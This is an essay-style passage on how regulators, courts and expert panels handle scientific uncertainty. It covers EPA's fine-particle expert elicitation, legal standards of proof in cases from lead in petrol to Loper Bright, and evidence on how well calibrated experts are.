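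An industry panel quoted in Woodworking Network's *EPA releases updated draft risk calculation for Formaldehyde* argues that formaldehyde acts where it enters the body and that irritation is the most sensitive sign of harm, so a limit low enough to prevent irritation would prevent the other effects too. The UCSF Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment objects that EPA's draft assumes no cancer risk below the threshold and disregards established evidence that formaldehyde causes cancer. Evidence about the mechanism is a proper reason to depart from a default, but EPA would have to show both that irritation comes first and that tumours cannot develop without irritation.

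### Five experts, then twelve

EPA's best-known expert elicitation concerned fine particles, specks less than 2.5 micrometres across that come from engines, power stations and fires and reach deep into the lungs. EPA had good data on people. In two American studies, the Six Cities study and the American Cancer Society study, researchers had followed large groups for years and found higher death rates where the air was dirtier. EPA used the results to predict how many deaths a rule would prevent. Preventing those deaths accounted for 85% to 95% of the dollar benefits in its main reviews of the Clean Air Act.

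The ranges around these predictions mostly reflected chance variation in the samples. They left out other uncertainties, such as whether the particles had caused the deaths and whether the effect continued in cleaner air. In 2002 the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academies, approved EPA's general approach but asked for probability distributions for the main uncertainties. It recommended formally eliciting expert judgment where data were scarce or conflicting.

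EPA and the White House budget office began with a pilot run by the consultancy Industrial Economics, which interviewed five experts for six to eight hours each. Peers had nominated the five from two National Research Council committees. The 2004 report, *An Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure*, reported median estimates ranging from about zero to a 0.7% rise in yearly deaths for each extra microgram of particles per cubic metre of air. All five experts saw at least a 5% chance that long-term exposure caused no deaths. The consultants warned EPA not to use the combined distribution of the experts' estimates directly in policy. They recommended holding a workshop before the interviews and using a panel large enough to represent scientific opinion. They also wanted EPA to find out whether test questions could show which experts were accurate.

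The full study included the workshop and a larger panel, but no such test. Industrial Economics' *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006) describes a two-part peer nomination process that selected eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one specialist in medicine. In January 2006 they met to discuss the evidence and comment on the questions. Each expert then gave an interview of about eight hours, much of it about how particles might kill, where the studies could have gone wrong and how likely the link was to be causal.

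The interviewers only then asked for the main number, the percentage by which yearly adult deaths in the United States would fall if the average concentration fell by one microgram. Each expert chose the shape of the curve and gave 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles, adjusting them while looking at a graph of what they implied. In June the experts saw each other's answers without names, but they were not asked to agree. Four revised their judgements, including one who changed his quantiles.

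The 12 experts' median estimates ranged from 0.7% to 1.6%. Ten experts thought it at least 90% likely that the particles caused deaths, while the other two gave 70% and 35%. The expert who gave 35% was also the only one to include a threshold, which he thought was 50% likely to exist. Almost all the experts gave wider ranges than the statistical ranges in the most influential studies, so the elicitation included uncertainty that EPA had previously left out.

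The consultants attributed the higher estimates mainly to new research, though using a different panel may also have contributed. The panel included Douglas Dockery and Arden Pope, who knew the data extremely well but were judging their own work, because they had led important publications from the two studies behind most of the estimates.

Six outside reviewers praised the study, but *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006), which summarises their comments, also records several criticisms. Warner North wanted at least one well-known sceptic on the panel, and others suggested more toxicologists or government scientists who assess evidence for standards. Douglas Crawford-Brown pointed out that the organisers had looked for experts through published papers, which could favour people who had found an effect.

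Several reviewers also worried about how the experts had handled causation. The experts could either include their doubts about causation in the distribution or state them separately, and Granger Morgan was unsure whether they had understood the first option. Crawford-Brown suspected that some had considered causation only at high concentrations, which would make them seem too confident about effects at low concentrations.

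### From deaths to dollars

A cost-benefit analysis converts such estimates into deaths avoided and then into dollars. In a region where 10,000 adults die each year, the 12 medians imply that cutting the particles by one microgram would prevent between 70 and 160 of those deaths. Economists value the avoided deaths using what people pay for small reductions in their own risk. If people pay $100 on average to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, the value is $10 million per death avoided, which is close to what EPA has used. The yearly benefit is then between $700 million and $1.6 billion.

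A sceptic who combined the panel's lowest median estimate with its lowest probability of causation would still expect about 25 fewer deaths, a benefit worth roughly $250 million. The regulator could justify controls costing $100 million on either view, but the sceptic would reject controls costing $500 million.

*How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick 2026) reports that EPA used the elicitation in dozens of cost-benefit analyses, including those for its 2006 and 2012 particle standards. Bryan Hubbell formerly led EPA's work on such benefits. The results did not decide either standard, because the Clean Air Act does not let EPA consider costs when it sets national limits on these pollutants. In 2006 EPA kept the annual limit at 15 micrograms, announcing the decision on the date of the final elicitation report. It lowered the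 limit to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. The cost-benefit figures helped EPA defend such decisions in public, and they could matter more in rules where the law allows it to consider costs.

### What later studies found

Later cohort studies, which follow large groups of people over time, allow a rough check on the panel. Daniel Krewski and colleagues extended the American Cancer Society study in 2009, and Johanna Lepeule and colleagues extended the Six Cities study in 2012. In 2017, Qian Di and colleagues studied about 60 million Americans in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Jie Chen and Gerard Hoek combined studies from many countries for the World Health Organization in 2020, and Maciej Strak and colleagues pooled eight European cohorts in 2021.

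| Source | Change in deaths per microgram |
|---|---|
| Pilot panel, medians | 0 to 0.7% |
| Full panel, medians | 0.7% to 1.6% |
| American Cancer Society study, 2009 | 0.6% |
| Six Cities, 2012 | 1.3% |
| Medicare, 2017 | 0.7% |
| Medicare, only where air was below 12 micrograms | 1.3% |
| Combined studies, 2020 | 0.8% |
| European cohorts, 2021 | 2.5% |

Most of these results fall within the full panel's range, often near the bottom, and most are above the pilot's range. The larger effect in cleaner air also supports the 11 experts who saw no good evidence for a threshold. But two of the later results come from the same cohorts the experts relied on, and all these researchers compared people in cleaner and dirtier places. If some unmeasured difference between those places misled the first researchers, it could have misled the later ones too. Studies of places where the air improved are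 better evidence of causation, because many differences between places change little over time. Hubbell and Krupnick cite two such studies in which Americans' life expectancy rose as particle levels fell.

### Europe's alternative to fixed defaults

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in food, asks its scientists to say how sure they are. Its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) divides the work of eliciting expert judgments among three groups. The first identifies the missing quantity and frames the question, the second chooses the experts and the method, and the third runs the elicitation. The method can be SHELF, Cooke's model or Delphi.

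*Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) applies to all of EFSA's scientific work. Assessors must list what could make their conclusion wrong and, where they can, express their overall uncertainty as a probability or range. They may describe probabilities in words only if the words have fixed meanings, so "very unlikely" means a probability of 5% to 10%. If they cannot give a probability for a source of uncertainty, they must say so and describe it. Politicians and officials decide how much caution the uncertainty calls for.

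EFSA also uses defaults, including a hundredfold factor between animals and people, and in routine assessments its scientists may treat these as covering the usual uncertainties. The difference appears in unusual cases. In 2023 an EFSA panel reassessed bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and can linings. It started from a dose linked to a change in the immune cells of mice, equivalent to 8.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of human body weight per day. The standard factors came to 25, but the panel judged it 57% to 73% probable that some other effect began at an even lower dose, so it doubled the factor to 50. Dividing the dose by 50 gave a daily limit of about 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram, 20,000 times lower than EFSA's 2015 limit.

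With a fixed default, every chemical gets the same treatment and companies have less to bargain over, but a reader cannot tell how likely the limit is to be safe. EFSA's panel gave a reason for its extra factor that others could examine and challenge. But the panel's probability did not settle the largest disagreement. Germany's risk assessment institute set a limit 1,000 times higher, largely because it did not accept the change in immune cells as evidence of harm to people.

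### EPA stops counting

In its January 2026 analysis of a rule on gas turbines, EPA (2026) announced that it would stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. It would report only the tons of emissions until it was "confident enough in the modeling". EPA argued that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. Analysts had often multiplied tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, although the effect of a ton depends on the weather and on how many people live nearby. EPA added that the effects become less certain as the air gets cleaner.

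These are weaknesses, especially the use of a national average. A spokesperson told Axios, in *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that leaving out a dollar value does not mean ignoring people's health. But readers cannot tell from tons of emissions alone how many people will fall ill, and the analysis includes no test for when EPA will be confident enough to resume estimating health benefits in dollars. Hubbell and Krupnick note that EPA still estimated costs in dollars, although these are also uncertain, and gave only a few lines to that uncertainty. The omission may have mattered little for the turbine rule, which EPA expected to cut nitrogen oxides by at most about 300 tons a year by 2032. It matters much more for large rules. In Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026), outside researchers put the air-pollution cost of repealing standards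 for cars and power plants at about $780 billion.

EPA has also changed who chooses its default assumptions for toxic chemicals. For decades a central programme called IRIS estimated how toxic chemicals were, and offices across the agency could use its estimates. In his April 2026 memo, Fotouhi told the offices that write regulations to choose the uncertainty factors and the shape of the dose-response curve themselves, to suit the law they apply. By then, according to ProPublica, EPA had moved most of the programme's scientists to other work.

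Fotouhi's main example is ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals need for sterilising equipment. Critics say that IRIS set its safe level at least 10,000 times below the level that occurs naturally in the body. Fotouhi blames two cautious choices, the curve and the use of an upper confidence limit, but these lowered the value by a factor of five at most. Without them, it would still be at least 2,000 times below the natural level. The natural level is not necessarily safe, since it may cause some cancers.

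Fotouhi has a better argument when he says that an office may need a different assessment for workers than for the general public. But the people who choose the factors will now be closer to those who know what a strict limit would cost, and may be tempted to let that cost influence their choice. SSHAC teams face the same temptation when they know how much shaking a reactor can withstand.

EPA still uses some defaults. In November 2025 it published the standard values it uses to assess new chemicals, as Bergeson & Campbell reported in *EPA Publishes Default Values Used in New Chemical Risk Assessments under TSCA*, and it has invited companies to send data that would improve them. EPA is also changing the evidence that assessments start from. In *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026), it renewed its commitment to replace tests on mammals with cell cultures and computer models where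 it can. These methods can be quicker and use human cells, but assessors will have to judge how a change in cultured cells relates to disease in a person, and a factor of ten for the difference between rats and people will not help with that judgment.

### The same doubt on both sides

When regulators set a reference dose, a missing study makes the limit stricter. In its turbine analysis, EPA left a benefit out of the comparison because its size was uncertain, which makes strict limits harder to defend. This difference can raise the suspicion that agencies decide what they want first and then cite uncertainty in support. The precautionary principle raises the same suspicion when people invoke it without saying how much evidence of danger they need.

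Which side benefits from uncertainty depends on the rule for acting when evidence is missing. An agency is harder to accuse of bad faith if it sets that rule before it knows which companies or communities will lose by it, and says what evidence would change its mind. It should also treat costs and benefits alike. EPA could have reported a wide range for the health benefits, as it did after 2006, and shown how the result would change if the particles were harmless at low concentrations.

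For the particle standard of 2024, that calculation would have been informative. Lisa Robinson, in *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, cites EPA's central estimates for the year 2032 of about $590 million in costs and over $22 billion in benefits. Even if there were some chance that the benefits were zero, the standard would be worth its cost as long as the probability that they were real exceeded

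0.59/22 ≈ 2.7%.

The most sceptical of the 12 experts put the probability of a causal link at 35%. If the benefits were only $1 billion, the probability needed to justify the standard's cost would be 59%, and he would have had good reason to oppose it.

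## How much proof does the law require before a regulator may act?

When someone challenges a safety regulation in court, the judges start with the statute behind it, which determines who had to prove what. Nuclear plants, medicines and pesticides need permission in advance, and the applicant has to show that they are safe enough. Under most workplace and pollution law, the agency has to show that something is dangerous enough to restrict, and until it does, a factory may keep using a solvent, for example.

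The same evidence can therefore lead to opposite outcomes. Suppose the evidence makes it 20% likely that a solvent causes cancer at ordinary exposures. A law that requires the agency to show that the solvent is more likely than not to be dangerous would allow its sale, while a law that requires the manufacturer to be 95% sure that it is safe would forbid it. The outcomes differ for any probability of danger between 5% and 50%.

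More of that gap comes from how strict the standard is than from who bears the burden. If the manufacturer only had to show that safety was more likely than not, it would win at 20% too. Who bears the burden would then matter only when the evidence was evenly balanced or absent, which is common when no experiment is possible. Statutes seldom give percentages, and "reasonable assurance" in nuclear licensing has none, so judges have had to work out what the words require.

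### Lead in petrol

Refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines more efficient, and by the mid-1970s about 90% of American petrol contained it. Cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. Lead is poisonous in high doses, but nobody had shown conclusively that the amount in the air made people ill. The Clean Air Act let EPA restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to cut lead in stages over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon, and the manufacturers sued.

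The D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) explains why no experiment could settle whether lead from gasoline endangered health. People had breathed lead at current levels for at most 20 years, and the feared effects might take a lifetime to appear. Everyone breathed it, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. People also absorbed lead from food and old paint, which made the effects of airborne lead hard to isolate. Giving volunteers higher doses to get results sooner would have been unethical.

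The manufacturers argued that EPA had to prove that lead from petrol alone caused harm, or at least probably did. A panel of three judges struck the regulation down, but the full court upheld it by five votes to four. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that endangering people means threatening them with harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, so a small chance of grave harm can justify action, as can a large chance of lesser harm. EPA could also count lead from petrol together with lead from other sources. For example, if diet and air each added 30 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, neither would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be.

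Wright wrote that judges would not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where a statute is precautionary and the evidence is uncertain. EPA could draw conclusions from trends, imperfect data and preliminary results, but it had to explain its reasoning and could not act on "hunches or wild guesses". The judges in the majority disagreed about how closely to check that reasoning. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought that judges without scientific training should focus on whether the agency had followed an open and fair procedure. Harold Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough to review the substance.

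EPA's judgement has held up well. In national surveys, Americans' average blood lead level fell from about 13 micrograms per decilitre in the late 1970s to about 3 around 1990. Food companies also stopped sealing cans with lead solder in those years, so the reduction of lead in petrol was not the only cause.

### Benzene and "significant risk"

In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene case. Benzene is a solvent and an ingredient of petrol. Studies had linked it to leukaemia in workers who breathed a lot of it, but there was little evidence about exposures at the legal limit of 10 parts per million. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) still cut the limit to 1 part per million. Its policy was to treat every dose of a carcinogen as unsafe unless someone clearly proved otherwise, and to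 set the lowest limit that industry could meet.

The justices struck down the new limit by five votes to four, but the majority didn't agree on the reasons. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the five, held that OSHA first had to find that the old limit left workers facing a significant risk. He wrote that a one in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of death from breathing petrol vapour significant. OSHA was left to decide where to draw the line between those odds, which differ by a factor of a million.

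Stevens did not require scientific certainty or an exact probability. OSHA could use cautious assumptions as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. It could also require medical tests for workers exposed below the limit, and tighten the limit if the tests showed harm. In a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined, he put the burden on OSHA to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". He contrasted this with pesticide law, under which Congress had deliberately made manufacturers prove that their products remained safe.

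Justice Lewis Powell added that OSHA could rely on "the weight of expert testimony and opinion" if it had good evidence that nobody could reasonably estimate the risk in numbers.

OSHA had an industry witness's estimate that current exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year working life, that is at most 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000 workers, which is close to the level of risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might call significant. OSHA rejected the estimate and made no finding of its own.

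Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that an agency with poor data would have to wait for deaths or deceive the public with a meaningless estimate. Legal Planet's *Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (2009) similarly argues that demands for numbers push agencies towards inaction or false certainty. Stevens answered Marshall that OSHA had not really tried to make an estimate, partly because it thought only absolute safety was acceptable. Later events support both men. OSHA adopted the limit of 1 part per million again in 1987, this time with a numerical risk assessment, which showed that an estimate was possible, but by then workers had spent most of a decade under the weaker limit.

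The more-likely-than-not test works badly for unlikely catastrophes. An agency passes if it is 60% sure that a chemical kills 1 worker in 1,000, but if it is 20% sure that the chemical kills 1 in 10, it fails if judges look only at the 20%, even though the expected number of deaths is more than 30 times higher. In the second case, the agency would do better to multiply the two figures and present its finding as a 1 in 50 risk of death. Wright's approach in the lead case, which weighs probability against severity, allows for this more easily.

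### Predictions and missing data

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's instruction that its licensing boards assume a nuclear waste repository would release nothing after it was sealed. The commission admitted that water might get in and carry radioactive material out, but considered this unlikely. The D.C. Circuit had rejected the assumption because it kept that uncertainty from ever affecting a decision to license a plant.

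All eight justices who took part sided with NRC, for three main reasons. First, NRC used the assumption only to assess individual plants, and was separately studying how to choose a repository. Second, the same table of environmental effects included a deliberately pessimistic assumption that all the radioactive gases in the fuel would escape before the repository closed. Third, NRC was making predictions at the frontiers of science, where a court "must generally be at its most deferential". NRC had also described the uncertainties openly.

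The second reason is weak, because gas that escapes in the first 20 years and water that leaks thousands of years later harm different people in different ways. Part of the prediction also looks less sound now, since the United States still has no repository for spent fuel from its power plants. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit set aside a later NRC decision on waste because NRC had not examined what would happen if nobody ever built one.

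According to Adler's *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny* (2021), judges arguably defer most to agencies on scientific and highly technical matters within the agencies' expertise. But 18 days after the nuclear waste decision, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court rejected the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The road safety agency had said it was no longer sure automatic belts would save many lives, because drivers could detach them. It had not considered requiring airbags alone. The justices wrote that an agency cannot justify a decision merely by citing "substantial uncertainty".

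In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decision even though relevant data had never been collected. The FCC had relaxed limits on how many broadcasters and newspapers one company could own in the same area. Opponents argued that this would leave fewer stations owned by women and minorities. The FCC's figures were poor, but according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project*, it had acknowledged the gaps and sought further studies. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Holding Emphasizes Importance of Building an Administrative Record* concludes that agencies have no general duty to commission their own research, and that people who want a different decision should supply the data.

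That lesson has limits. Congress can require an agency to do research, and the FCC was predicting market effects, with no lives at stake. In the Benzene case, a lower court had held that OSHA could not ban skin contact with benzene before doing a simple test of whether skin absorbs it. The Supreme Court left open whether OSHA had to do the test first. An agency that ignores a cheap and decisive test is probably in a weaker position than the FCC was.

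### What *Loper Bright* changed

Beginning in 1984, the *Chevron* doctrine required American courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still draw on the agency's view. They still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices deferentially, as long as the agency has reasoned its way to them.

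In the 1976 lead case, the judges gave "great deference" to EPA's view that "will endanger" covers a significant risk of harm. Judges today would decide for themselves what those words mean. If they agreed with EPA, they would still defer to its assessment of the medical evidence, but if they decided that the words required probable harm, the same evidence might not be enough. An agency that regulates an uncertain risk under a vague statute is therefore at greater risk of losing in court than it used to be, even if its science is good.

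In May 2025 the Supreme Court confirmed that courts still defer to agencies on scientific questions. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah, after a 3,600-page environmental review that did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining the line would cause. The D.C. Circuit found the review inadequate, and all eight justices who took part voted to reverse. The majority wrote that judges should not micromanage an agency's reasonable choices about how much detail to include. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Seven County v. Eagle County* notes that the opinion cites the nuclear waste case as "black-letter administrative law".

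*Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a *Harvard Law Review* comment on the decision, argues that the Court can now choose the outcome by labelling an issue as either a question of law or a matter of agency judgement. The statute required a "detailed" statement. The justices called the meaning of that word a question of law for them to decide, but within a few sentences treated the amount of detail as a matter for the agency. The criticism has force because the boundary between law and judgement matters far more than it did before 2024. Bolinder (2026) sees no conflict between the two kinds of review, arguing that judges should interpret statutes independently and otherwise uphold any agency decision that is "reasonable and reasonably explained".

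Courts still rule against agencies whose reasoning is inadequate. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a plan to reduce smog because EPA had probably not explained whether the plan would still make sense if many of the states it covered dropped out. Mondaq reports that, after the railway decision, a trial judge threw out a Forest Service plan that the agency had declared protective without establishing where its temporary roads would run. The railway and nuclear waste cases arose under a law that only requires agencies to study environmental effects. Judges may review agencies' decisions more strictly when a statute requires an agency to show that something is safe.

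Judicial deference helped EPA restrict lead, but it also helped other agencies license reactors, approve a railway and relax ownership limits, so it does not favour caution.

### Precaution in Europe

The EU's treaties include the precautionary principle, which allows regulators to act before the evidence is complete. Its best-known wording comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under that wording, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Janssen and van Asselt note in *The Precautionary Principle in Court* that the principle has no single accepted definition, so European judges struggle to decide when an authority has used it legitimately.

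The leading judgment concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that Pfizer sold for animal feed. Farmers gave small doses to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Doctors feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance to bacteria that infect people, making a related human medicine ineffective. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk, but the EU's governments banned this use of the drug in 1998. Pfizer sued, claiming errors in the risk assessment and misuse of the precautionary principle. The Court of First Instance rejected all its claims, according to UNEP (2002).

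According to *Precautionary Principle*, a commentary on the judgment, the court does not require authorities to have conclusive evidence that the risk is real or of how serious the harm would be. But they cannot rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Before acting, they must carry out a risk assessment that considers the probability and severity of the harm. The governments could overrule their own scientific committee only if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific quality as its opinion.

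This is close to what the D.C. Circuit had said about lead, including that hunches are not enough. It lets regulators act without proof but not on pure speculation. Most real disputes fall between those limits, where the court largely left the choice to the politicians.

European judges have also used the precautionary principle to overturn approvals. Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats the principle as a limit on the EU institutions' discretion. In 2007 the same court annulled the EU's approval of the weedkiller paraquat, partly because the European Commission had not dealt with studies suggesting a link to Parkinson's disease. Those studies raised a reasonable doubt about safety that nobody had resolved, and this was enough to defeat the approval without proof that paraquat causes the disease.

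### Acting now and looking for evidence

The World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on sanitary measures, in force since 1995, covers trade restrictions that protect people, animals and plants from disease, pests and unsafe food. Countries normally have to base such restrictions on a risk assessment. When the scientific evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a country to act provisionally on the information it has, but the country must seek the additional information needed for a more objective assessment and review the measure within a reasonable time.

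The duty to look for evidence is enforceable. Japan used to make exporters prove separately for each variety of apple, cherry and other fruit that fumigation killed a pest called the codling moth. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Japan could not rely on Article 5.7, because it had not gathered evidence on whether the varieties differed and had not reviewed the requirement in time. In a 2003 case over apples and a plant disease called fire blight, the Appellate Body held that Article 5.7 applies only when the evidence is insufficient for an adequate risk assessment, so uncertainty alone is not enough.

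This reverses the position in *Prometheus*, where the agency could rely on the data it already had. It also resembles NICE's managed access, in which a product is used while evidence is collected, though a product under a provisional restriction might not be in use. The arrangement works best when research can answer the question within a few years. If no feasible study could answer it, a country can keep seeking evidence in good faith and still have a "provisional" measure decades later. It could at least study the parts of the problem that can be tested by experiment.

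### Can precaution forbid everything?

The best-known objection to the precautionary principle, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is that almost every option carries some risk of serious harm, including doing nothing. If uncertainty about harm is enough to forbid an action, the principle forbids approving a new drug because it may have side effects, and also forbids withholding it because patients may die without it. People escape the contradiction only by ignoring some risks, usually the less familiar or less visible ones.

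As refiners gave up lead, for example, many turned to an additive called MTBE, which also reduced smog and was in wide use by the 1990s. But buried fuel tanks leaked it, tens of thousands of them before the decade was out, and it polluted groundwater across the country (McGarity, 2019, *MTBE*).

One reply is that the objection holds only against an extreme version of the principle. The Rio wording removes one argument for delay without forbidding anything, and it limits precaution to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Requiring a risk assessment removes many of the remaining contradictions, because an authority has to compare a danger supported by evidence with the dangers of acting. But a principle this modest lets an agency act while giving it little guidance on which option to choose.

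Another reply is that regulators should examine a substitute as carefully as the original. The Clean Air Act already required EPA, before prohibiting an additive, to find that its replacement would not produce emissions that endangered people as much. The D.C. Circuit noted that on its face this requirement did not apply to lead, because EPA was only reducing it. The requirement also covered only emissions, and MTBE did its damage by leaking. McGarity identifies five points at which EPA or Congress could have prevented the MTBE crisis or made it much smaller. On that account, regulators gave the replacement too little scrutiny, which is a reason to apply precaution to substitutes as well as originals, but hardly a reason to have kept lead in gasoline.

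### A record that a court can review

American judges assess a decision on the reasons the agency gave at the time, and its lawyers cannot supply better ones later. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026) reports that a D.C. Circuit judge has suggested an exception after *Loper Bright*, but only for pure questions of what a statute means. An agency that relies on expert judgement therefore has to write down its case before it acts. To survive review under the decisions above, the record should contain:

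- the test in the statute, and a finding that answers it in the statute's own terms, which OSHA failed to make about benzene;
- the evidence on both sides, with reasons for rejecting contrary studies or official scientific advice;
- an explanation of why better evidence was not available, including whom the agency asked for data and which tests it considered;
- the assumptions that fill the gaps, the scientific support for each, and whether the decision would change if they were wrong;
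- the obvious alternatives and the risks they carry;
- for a provisional measure, what evidence the agency is seeking and when it will review the decision.

If the agency elicited the judgement from a panel of experts, the record should also fully document how it did so. No court in these cases required a formal elicitation, but a judge has to find a rational connection between the evidence and the decision, and a bare statement that the experts agreed gives little basis for finding one.

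EPA's work on lead is a good model. The agency published three successive documents on the health effects and discussed studies for and against. After the first round of comments, it gave up trying to identify the exact amount of airborne lead that was dangerous and analyzed people's total exposure instead.

A detailed record also makes it harder for a later administration to reverse the decision without new evidence. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), an agency may change its policy without proving that the new one is better. But if the new policy contradicts factual findings behind the old one, the agency must explain in more detail why it no longer accepts them.

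## How accurate are experts when their answers can be checked?

A court can check whether an agency explained its reliance on experts, but a carefully documented judgement can still be wrong. Researchers test how far experts can be trusted by asking them about quantities that have been measured or soon will be. In tests of more than a hundred panels, most of the experts were overconfident.

### Ranges that are too narrow

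When people give a range they are 90% sure contains the true value, it usually does so only about half the time, according to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). The researchers asked students at a Californian university and computing professionals about the university and the computing industry, so that each group was expert on one subject. Experts were about as overconfident as novices. Their ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so they missed the true value about as often.

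Asking the question differently can reduce experts' overconfidence. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes an experiment in which experts gave a lower limit, an upper limit and a best guess, and only then said how confident they were in the range. The IDEA protocol uses the same order. The experts' 80% ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, considerably better than in earlier studies.

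The largest collection of such evidence is experts' answers to the seed questions in Cooke's classical model. Cooke and Goossens published the results of the first 45 panels in 2008, and by 2025 there were 107, on subjects from volcanoes to gas pipes. *A study of expert overconfidence* (Lin and Bier, 2008) examined about 5,000 of the experts' 90% ranges and found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions.

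In *Expert Elicitation* (2018), Abigail Colson and Roger Cooke scored 320 experts from 33 studies. Only 87 had a calibration score above 0.05, the usual cut-off in a statistical test. If all 320 had been perfectly calibrated, about 16 would have scored below it. More than half scored under 0.005. An expert answering ten questions can score that badly if six of the true values fall outside their 90% ranges, three on each side, or if all ten fall on the same side of their median estimates.

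About four-fifths of the panels still included at least one expert who passed, but fellow experts could not reliably identify who it was. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels by Mark Burgman and colleagues, which found that experts' rankings of each other matched experience and publication records but not performance. An agency that chooses its panel by reputation may therefore get well-informed people whose probabilities are unreliable.

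### The dispute over weighting

Cooke's remedy is to give the better-scoring experts more weight. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), Colson and Cooke compared this performance weighting with equal weighting in the same 33 studies. They scored each combined estimate by multiplying its calibration and information scores. Performance weighting scored higher in all but one study, typically by a factor of about 3.4.

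That comparison is biased in the method's favor, because the same seed questions were used to set the weights and to judge the result. The decision analyst Robert Clemen therefore removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested the weighted combination on the missing question. Weighting did better in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they looked at 40.

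Cooke replied that removing one question biases the test against weighting. Suppose one forecaster gives every coin toss an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails they have equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one tail from the record, the first forecaster seems four times as good, and the combined probability of tails drops to

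(4/5 × 0.2) + (1/5 × 0.8) = 0.32.

The tester then scores the combination on the removed tail. The reverse happens each time a head is removed, so weighting always looks worse than it is.

Colson and Cooke instead set the weights with 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 when a study has ten questions. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, the probability of such a result would be about 1 in 1,000. Its typical advantage, however, shrank to a factor of about 1.4. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) later extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42.

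Performance weights had the advantage because they produced narrower ranges. On new questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. The information score in the 2017 study was about twice as high with performance weights, which roughly halves the width of a 90% range. Narrower ranges may help a regulator estimating an ordinary cost, but a regulator worried about a worst case needs to know that the range still includes it.

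Critics also doubt that a few seed questions can identify lasting skill. Lin and Wang (2008), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that experts differed less from each other than questions did, and concluded that choosing experts by score may help little. To test whether the differences between experts were just luck, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, shuffled the answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of the shuffled ones in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected from luck alone.

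Both sides seem partly right. In *Wisdom or Madness* (2025), Cooke reports that where the truth fell within an expert's distribution depended much more on the question than on the expert, while whether it fell inside the expert's 90% range depended more on the expert. Seed questions therefore seem better at identifying experts who know how wide to make their ranges than experts who know the answer.

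Individual weights can also be unstable. In a study of melting ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the analysts recalculated the weights leaving out three questions at a time. Eight experts received weight in at least some of these runs, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their tests support the method but don't validate any particular set of weights. Because Cooke invented the method, more tests by outsiders would be valuable. On present evidence, performance weighting is worth using where good seed questions exist, with the equal-weight result shown beside it.

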